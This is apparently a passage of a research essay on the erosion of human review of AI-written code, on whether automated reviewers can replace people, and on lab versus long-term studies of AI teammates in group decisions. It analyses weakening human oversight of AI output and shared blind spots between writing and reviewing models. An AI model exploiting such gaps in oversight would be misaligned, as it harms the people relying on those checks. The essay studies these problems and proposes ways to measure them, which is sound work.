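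Human review has also become less detailed in open-source AI research repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, as in early 2024. But by June 2026, comments per thousand lines on those pull requests had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level. For pull requests with detected AI use, the figure was 36%. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers could have written as many comments as before and still covered each line less closely.

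### Measuring what reviewers miss

A team can measure the catch rate directly by planting known faults in ordinary-looking changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. The team blocks the faulty changes from being merged. In the example, approval is 94%, so reviewers stop 6% of changes. If they catch 75% of the planted faults, about 8% of real changes are faulty (6 divided by 0.75), and if they catch 30%, about 20% are.

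Forty planted faults would be enough to tell those cases apart, since the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. Detecting a fall from 75% to 65% would take about 330 faults in each period. The planted faults must also resemble real ones, because reviewers might catch every misspelled variable and still miss a design that loses customers' data.

Planting faults at random could also separate the three explanations. A firm could compare catch rates in busy and quiet weeks to test for workload, and give some reviewers a month without AI code to test for habituation. It could also plant more faults for some teams and see whether they start to look more closely, as calibrated reviewers should. Reviewers need to agree to these audits in advance without knowing when they will happen. Knowing about the audits may make reviewers more careful than usual, so the results may not apply to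 a firm that never runs them.

In independent re-review, new reviewers read a random sample of changes that the team has already accepted, without seeing the original comments. Suppose they read 200 changes and catch 75% of the remaining faults. They would find about three faults if the code had improved, and about 22 if the original reviewers had become careless. In practice, the remaining faults are probably harder to find, and the new reviewers may have the same blind spots as the original ones, so the count is a minimum. Unlike planting, re-review puts no artificial faults into anyone's work.

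Long-run defect records cover the faults that eventually cause trouble. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for organizations to analyze these defects by how much human and automated review the code had received. Teams send their riskiest changes to their best reviewers, which can bias the comparison. Every change also needs the same follow-up period, or recent code will look better because people have had less time to find its faults.

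Existing defect records give mixed results about agents' code:

- *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones.
- *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted those by the agent Codex at about half the human rate and those by Devin at about 1.3 times it, while three other agents were statistically indistinguishable from humans.

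A fix and a revert are different outcomes, and pooling results from several agents can hide large differences between the agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that the choice of unit, time window and comparison group can decide whether agents' code looks better or worse than human code. One study it describes found that agents' code disappeared at about the same rate as human code but needed more corrective maintenance. A firm should therefore make these choices before looking at its own results.

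The number of faults in merged code also depends on both how many the programmers made and how many the reviewers caught. A higher fix rate might come from worse code that reviewers checked as carefully as before. Combining defect records with the approval rate helps separate the two. If reviewers approve 94% of changes and reject the rest as faulty, and 2% of all changes are approved but later prove faulty, then 8% were faulty before review and reviewers caught three-quarters of those. None of the studies of reviewers' habits above had such a measure for the same reviews.

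### Can automated review replace people?

If a machine finds as many faults as human reviewers do, it may not matter that people read less. Monperrus makes the strongest case for this view. He argues that human review can't keep up with coding agents, and that people end up approving code because it looks right and passes its tests. He suggests that agents could check every change, leaving people to handle high-risk changes, new designs and decisions for which someone must be legally accountable. He argues from earlier evidence and reports no new experiment. His most convincing point is that requiring a human signature achieves little if nobody reads the code.

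*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on 1,000 open-source pull requests with known bugs. People had caught the bug before merging in half of the pull requests and after merging in the rest. The best agent listed the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model from five months earlier.

| | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people missed until later | All |
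|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Best automated reviewer | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Either one | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The human score of 50% results from how the researchers chose the bugs and does not measure how good people are at review. If people normally catch a share $h$ of the bugs that anyone eventually finds, the agent's catch rate, using the table's figures, is $0.796h + 0.642(1-h)$, which equals $h$ when $h$ is about 76%. The agent would therefore match the careful reviewers in the example, who catch 75% of faults, and catch far more than those who catch 30%. Adding the agent to the careful reviewers could raise the total to about 91%.

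That 91% depends on people reviewing as well with the agent as without it. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study of expert developers in which AI-generated reviews redirected their attention. The developers found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody found. The agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

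Automated reviewers do much worse where there is no clear right answer. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Given the same changes and access to the full repository, the best of three automated reviewers raised only 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. The scoring was strict and gave no credit for valid concerns that people had missed, so it understates the usefulness of automated review. The automated reviewers concentrated on formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed what was missing, out of date or unjustified. Automated review can therefore overlook a well-written rule that the team shouldn't have.

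Monperrus acknowledges another risk, which is that similar models used to write and review code may share blind spots. The reviewer would then miss the faults that the writing model tends to make. Many of the benchmark's pull requests date from before coding agents existed, so its catch rates may be too high for code that a similar model wrote. The firm could test this by planting the kinds of faults that its own assistant makes.

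Replacing human reviewers also changes who can object. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects as they moved from human to automated review. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person typically added one short comment. These reviews were faster than human-only reviews in many of the projects, but not better by the study's measures of the review process.

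One of these measures was whether the same reviewer handled at least half of an author's pull requests. This happened in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those involving agents. Part of the increase is almost inevitable, because a project that installs one AI reviewer will use it for nearly everyone. Even so, fewer independent readers see the code. Monperrus also concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations through which people pass on what they know, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to compensate.

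Automated review is therefore a good addition, and for finding ordinary bugs it may already be better than a hurried human approval, but the evidence doesn't show that it can replace people without loss. Studies that count reviews also need to separate human checks from automated ones, since counting both as human oversight would badly overstate how much checking people do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

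### Little evidence from medicine

Medical imaging is a natural second field to study, because doctors read many similar images and often learn later whether they were right. But no published longitudinal study appears to track how a group of doctors changes its checking of AI results. The closest evidence concerns individual skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, of 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland. The share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

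That result is worrying, but the study had no comparison group, and a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. It also measured what doctors find on their own, not whether they question the AI's findings or each other's. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial in Norway, likewise measured how often doctors detected growths.

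Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they had learned where the AI often goes wrong and rechecked those findings more carefully. This may be true, but radiologists who had grown used to the AI and become less careful might sincerely say the same. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* offers a way to track how often each reader agrees with the AI from one session to the next, although it has so far been tested only in a computer-based feasibility study. A hospital that used it would also need to mix in scans with known diagnoses, including some the AI gets wrong, because agreement may rise either when the AI improves or when doctors stop checking.

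## Whether short laboratory tests miss slow effects on deciding groups

If an AI assistant changes a group slowly, short experiments may end too early to detect it. In a typical experiment on AI in group decisions, a few strangers join a chat, settle one question and leave, whereas code reviewers work with the same colleagues for months and record each decision. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 62 studies of people learning with AI, most of which tested a single short intervention.

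Mitchell and colleagues make the general case for measuring over longer periods. In one of their examples, a person shows signs of poor mental health ten times while talking to a chatbot. Within one conversation this may be curiosity, but across ten weekly conversations it may point to a serious problem. Someone who evaluates one conversation at a time can't tell these cases apart. Applied to groups that decide together, the argument would run like this:

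1. Some effects of an assistant on how groups decide grow with exposure.
2. These effects need more time, shared history or coverage than a laboratory session provides.
3. Early results do not reliably predict later ones.
4. Short laboratory tests therefore miss these effects.

The argument depends on the claim about prediction, because an early measurement of a group might help predict later effects, just as blood pressure helps predict strokes that may be years away. The conclusion also applies only to effects that grow. Some harms to deciding groups seem to appear at once, and a short test can detect those.

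### A cost that appears within minutes

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nixon and other researchers asked students to decide whether to send a rescue team up a mountain for a stranded climber while a storm was building. Each group discussed this by text chat for about 18 minutes. Midway through, the students learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route. Of the 33 groups, 17 had three students. The other 16 had two students and an AI member, which ran on a small Google model and had the persona of a fellow student.

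SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports that the AI talked more than anyone else in all 16 groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students in those groups also took up each other's ideas less.

| Average per student | Three students | Two students and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| How much she responded to others' messages | 0.098 | 0.065 |
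| How much others responded to hers | 0.099 | 0.068 |
| Sense of belonging | 5.27 | 4.58 |

(The first two scores come from software that compares the content of each message with earlier ones. The difference in belonging was borderline after a correction for multiple tests.)

The researchers tested in four ways whether the difference between the two kinds of group grew during the discussion, and found no sign that it did. They concluded that the negative effect was "immediate rather than emergent." That is reasonable for the 18 minutes they studied, but it leaves open whether the effect would fade over six months, as people learned to skim the AI's messages, or grow as they lost the habit of answering each other.

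The choice of control group also affects what the result means. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that groups of two people behave differently from groups of three, whether or not an AI is present. The experiment estimates the effect of replacing a third student with an AI. A firm may instead add an AI to an existing committee without replacing anyone. Estimating the effect of adding an AI would require a comparison with pairs of students who have no third member.

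Graffius also notes that the researchers did not deliberately vary how much the AI talked. Students felt less valued in groups where it talked more (a correlation of −0.52), but with only 16 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03. The AI may have left people less room to talk, or it may have filled the silence in groups that were already going badly.

Other short experiments also found early effects on how people treat each other. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomized trial with undergraduates, all-human teams reported learning more from each other and considering ideas more inclusively than teams with an AI member. Two randomized experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) found that exposure to AI changed how teammates dealt with one another. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) found mixed effects: a GPT-4 teammate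 dominated the discussion, but the people working with it used more social language.

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) suggests a reason why people might turn away from each other so quickly. Participants discussed ethical questions in groups that included both people and AI agents. They considered the human answers more valuable but found it easier to question the AI, because a follow-up question to a person might seem confrontational and damage a relationship. So they asked the AI instead and exchanged less with each other. This doesn't depend on a habit forming, so it can happen in the first minute. It may also be strongest among strangers, because people who have argued with each other for years have a better idea of how a colleague will take a hard question.

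### What a group of strangers lacks

Some slow effects are the gradual loss of a shared habit, and strangers have no shared habits to lose. Suppose a planning committee relies on one member, a former lawyer, to spot legal problems. It then starts using an assistant that finds most of them, and colleagues gradually stop sending her their drafts. In the first month she still sees the difficult cases. Two years later, half the committee is new and doesn't know she was a lawyer, so nobody asks her about the problems the assistant misses. A laboratory experiment with strangers would measure the assistant's help with legal problems but not this loss, because the participants had never relied on one another.

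In the laboratory, researchers can give every member of a group the assistant, which avoids the low coverage of the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial. But a real committee also depends on people outside the committee. If every department drafts its proposals with the same assistant, the committee may have fewer distinct options before it meets. An experiment that gives all groups the same list of options can't detect this.

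### One working day at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with experienced professionals instead of students. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble took part in one-day online workshops. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants worked on real problems from their own business units, and expert evaluators scored the results without knowing who had used AI.

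| | Quality, in standard deviations above working alone without AI | Share of solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. The evidence is weaker for groups. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations above pairs without it, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between 15.0% and 9.5%.

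Each person or pair in the workshop also came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people and pairs with AI. Picking at random would find the best idea 20% of the time. With 115 pairs in one condition and 126 in the other, the margin of error on the 13-point difference is about 12 points, so this result needs repeating. The ideas that people chose with AI were still better on average, because their ideas were better overall.

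*The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the AI may have approved ideas too readily, or that people were less familiar with ideas they had developed with it. Under either explanation, one day of data can't show the long-term effect. People might learn to discount the AI's praise within a month, or they might get less practice at judging ideas and become worse at it.

This short experiment's random assignment and blind scoring give good evidence that AI improved the work of people working alone that day, and its separate steps help show where the improvement came from. The paper describes its findings on emotions as immediate reactions and notes that the participants were largely unfamiliar with each other.

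A firm might still draw a long-term conclusion from the 2024 result and stop pairing people. Without AI, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both produced more balanced solutions. Ending the pairing would be risky, because the participants had spent ten to twelve years at the company on average. A chemist who has spent that long in meetings with marketers may be able to tell which of the AI's marketing ideas are sensible. If the firm stops pairing its staff, chemists who join later may never learn this, and the result may no longer hold for them.

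### Five weeks with the same AI teammate

Nixon and colleagues' *Out of sync* provides the most direct evidence that a deciding group's response to an AI assistant can change with repeated contact. Forty-eight students in 17 teams solved problems by chat for about ten minutes a week with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy. Nine teams had a version that challenged quick agreement (the Cognitive Agent), and eight had a version that invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged overlooked ideas (the Supportive Agent). Both versions controlled the timing of their own messages.

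| | First session | Later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Social language in replies to the AI | More toward the Supportive Agent | No growth in the difference |
| How helpful students rated the AI | Supportive Agent lower | Still lower every time |
| How well students thought the team collaborated | Supportive-Agent teams lower | Supportive-Agent teams higher by the last session analyzed |

After one session, the Cognitive Agent had the higher ratings for both helpfulness and collaboration. By the fifth session, it still led on helpfulness but had fallen behind on collaboration, a change that a one-session study would have missed. The helpfulness ratings rose and fell with how much the AI wrote in each session, and students' trust in AI before the course did not predict them. So even within a single experiment, whether an early result predicts a later one can depend on which outcome is measured.

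The evidence for the crossover is suggestive at best. The main analysis covers only sessions one, two, four and five, because the third had a technical fault and the sixth had much longer task instructions. The collaboration rating averages three questions, about combining ideas, building on each other's ideas and dealing with disagreement. The answers agreed only modestly (a reliability of 0.64, where 1 is perfect), so the average may not measure a single thing. Positive words in the students' spoken reflections showed a similar crossover. The evidence for a difference in social language was weaker than for the other results, with a p-value of 0.095.

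The experiment also had no teams without AI. Student teams often get along better after a few weeks, so the Supportive-Agent teams might have improved at the normal rate while the Cognitive Agent held its teams back. The experiment can show that the two roles had different effects over time, but not that either one helped.

After the first session, the researchers also changed both versions of the AI in response to instructor feedback, to address a perception that it contributed little. Nixon and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the difference between the roles, since both versions changed in the same way at the same time. But the same change could help one role more than the other, so some of the rise after the first session might come from the change rather than from exposure. Checking whether the difference kept changing between sessions two and five would help separate these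 effects.

Even if the crossover is real, its cause is unclear. The Supportive Agent may have gradually taught teams to include everyone. Or the students may have bonded over their annoyance with the agent, which some of them called a "cheerleader" or a "yes-man." The teams that rated the AI less helpful improved most (a correlation of 0.64), which fits the second explanation. The cause matters to firms because they would be unlikely to want an assistant that brings teams together by irritating them.

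### How many teams an early measurement needs

A slow effect can be real from the first week and still be too small to detect. Suppose an assistant reduces contact among the members of a team by 0.5% a week, and teams differ in how much contact they have, with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

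$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\text{sd}}{\text{effect}}\right)^2 \approx 16 \left(\frac{\text{sd}}{\text{effect}}\right)^2$$

teams with the assistant and the same number without it. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Week | Fall in contact | Teams needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | about 3,650 |
| 12 | 5.8% | 423 |
| 26 | 12.2% | 97 |
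| 52 | 22.9% | 28 |

Measuring at week 26 instead of week 4 makes the effect about six times as large, so the trial needs about one thirty-eighth as many teams. After one hour of a 40-hour week, contact would have fallen by only about 0.0125%. Detecting that would require about 92 million teams in each arm, so no laboratory could find this effect by measuring contact directly.

Measuring each team before the trial reduces the number of teams needed. If the correlation between a team's earlier and later contact is $\rho$, adjusting for the earlier level multiplies that number by $1-\rho^2$. The correlation is usually higher over short periods, so the adjustment usually helps short trials more. With a correlation of 0.9 over four weeks and 0.6 over 26, the trial would need about 694 teams per arm at week 4 and 62 at week 26. Waiting until week 26 would then reduce the number of teams needed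 by a factor of about 11, compared with 38 without the adjustment.

Longer studies also lose more teams to breakups, which the formula doesn't account for. If 2% of teams dissolve each week, a researcher has to start with about 164 teams per arm to have 97 left after 26 weeks. The remaining teams may also be the ones that got on well, with or without the assistant.

A longer trial has little advantage when an effect appears immediately. If contact fell by 12.2% on the first day and stayed at that level, 97 teams per arm would be enough to detect the drop in any week, and fewer teams would drop out of a short trial.

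By the same formula, an experiment with 16 groups per arm, such as the rescue experiment, can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Its four null results for change over time therefore do not rule out moderate growth, even within the 18 minutes. With eight or nine teams per arm, the threshold is about 1.4 standard deviations. Nixon and colleagues estimated the crossover at 1.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 2.35. When a study this small finds a significant effect, the estimate is likely to be too large, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

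### What laboratories can do about it

Laboratory studies don't have to be short. The five-week experiment brought the same teams back every week and kept most of the control that a laboratory offers. But by the fifth session, its students had spent only about 50 minutes chatting with the AI, which an engineer can exceed on her first morning with an assistant. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about repeated meetings over five weeks, but very little about heavy use.

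A better version would include teams without AI and would introduce the AI to some teams in the first week and to others in the fourth. In the fifth week, the members of every team would have known each other for the same time, but some teams would have had much more exposure to the AI. Comparing the teams would help separate the effect of exposure from the way any new team settles down.

Laboratory experiments also give clearer evidence about causes, because researchers can keep the model fixed, give every group the same task and keep control groups from using their own assistants. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 93 whole groups to discuss moral questions with a supportive AI, a contrarian AI or no AI. Because 31 of the groups were all human, researchers can compare each kind of AI with no AI, which the five-week experiment did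 not allow. However, the groups with AI again had one fewer person than the all-human groups.

Experiments like this can also isolate one feature of an assistant. In a short study of 905 people in groups of three, *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that contrarian AI personas reduced psychological safety, the sense that a person can speak up without being punished for it. A field study of a commercial assistant would struggle to find this, because the vendor usually gives everyone the same persona. The result also complicates the five-week experiment, because a member who challenges the group may make it less comfortable. But comfort and decision quality are different, and neither result shows which persona leads to better decisions.

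Mitchell and colleagues compare field studies and simulations as alternatives to controlled experiments. Field studies capture natural behavior at scale, but outside events can confound them, and AI companies hold most of the data. Simulations, in which language models play the users, cost less than long trials and don't expose real people to harm. But simulated conversations become unrealistic over long periods, and they can't reveal risks absent from the models' training data. A simulated committee would therefore help researchers plan a trial, for instance to estimate how many meetings the trial needs, but it would be poor evidence about what a real committee will do after a year.

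### Predicting a later effect from an early one

The most ambitious reply is to predict the slow effect instead of waiting for it. A surrogate outcome is a short-term measure used to predict a long-term effect. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an assistant will affect the share of a committee's decisions that it has to reverse within a year. She has no time to wait, so she counts the objections that people raise in each meeting. Older records show how objections relate to later reversals. Let $h(S)$ be the share of decisions that committees with $S$ objections per meeting went on to reverse. Her prediction of the assistant's effect is

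$$E[h(S) \mid \text{assistant}] - E[h(S) \mid \text{no assistant}].$$

This works only if, among committees with the same number of objections, those with and without the assistant go on to reverse the same share of decisions. In symbols, with $Y$ for later reversals and $A$ for having the assistant,

$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S).$$

The number of objections in the trial can predict the assistant's effect on later reversals only if the assistant affects reversals entirely by changing that number. The relationship between objections and reversals in the older records must also still hold for the committees in the trial.

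Suppose that in older records, committees with four objections per meeting reversed 20% of their decisions and committees with six reversed 10%. An assistant that suggests counterarguments raises objections from four to six, so the researcher predicts that reversals will fall by ten percentage points. But members come to expect the assistant to find the problems, so they stop reading the papers before the meeting, and the six objections become mostly generic. A year later, the committees with the assistant have reversed 25% of their decisions, while similar committees without it are still at 20%. Reversals rose instead of falling because the assistant also changed how members prepared.

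An early measure can fail as a surrogate for a later outcome even if nobody prepares less. Committees with good chairs may have both raised more objections and made better decisions. An assistant that adds objections doesn't improve the chair, so the number of reversed decisions might not change. A strong correlation with the later outcome is therefore not enough to make the early measure a reliable surrogate.

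In the five-week experiment, students' ratings of the AI's helpfulness would have been a poor surrogate for collaboration, since the teams with the lower-rated AI finished ahead on collaboration. The students' first-session ratings of their own collaboration would also have predicted the wrong result.

A surrogate is safer when the researcher measures more of the ways an assistant might affect a decision. In the committee example, the researcher could have recorded how many members opened the papers beforehand, and would have seen the warning within weeks. She would still need at least one trial long enough to record both the early measures and the later reversals. After that, shorter trials could use the same measures, as long as people used the assistant in much the same way.

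### When the model is obsolete before the results arrive

A long study may finish after its model is obsolete. The Procter & Gamble workshops, which took each participant one day, used GPT-4 in mid-2024, and vendors have since released several generations of stronger models. A firm that follows its committees for a year and then spends months on the analysis may learn about an assistant it no longer uses. If it upgrades during the study, it has to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of longer exposure to an assistant.

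Short tests also become outdated, but researchers can repeat them quickly. They could rerun the 18-minute rescue task with each new model and learn within weeks whether the AI still talked too much and whether people still answered each other less.

How quickly a result goes out of date depends on its cause. If students ignored each other because the AI wrote too many messages, a vendor could fix that by changing a setting. If people turn to an AI because questioning a colleague feels awkward, a better model may make this worse, because its answers give them less reason to ask a person. A long study is most useful when it identifies such a cause and shows how long its effect takes to develop. Repeated short tests can then check whether the cause still applies with newer models.

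### Committees, juries and boards

None of these experiments followed a real committee, jury or board over time. The participants were mostly students or colleagues who barely knew each other, and their decisions usually had no consequences for them. The closest field evidence concerns code reviewers, who decide together whether to accept a change, but the records don't show whether reviewers who approve more changes have become careless or are looking at better code.

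How much a short test can reveal about a real group depends on how that group works. Jurors are typically strangers who decide one case and then disband, so a single laboratory session resembles their situation fairly well, although real deliberations can last much longer and matter far more. One trial leaves little time for a slow change in how jurors treat each other. Board members may serve together for years and know who tends to object and who usually gives way, so a single session resembles their situation less well and could miss slow changes.

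Timing is also harder to judge for a board, which may meet only once a quarter. The five-week experiment can't show whether its crossover depended on the time that passed or the number of team meetings. If it depended on meetings, a similar change in a quarterly board would take about a year to appear, because its first and fifth meetings are a year apart. If it depended on time, the change could be complete by the second meeting, unless members have to talk to each other in between for it to happen.
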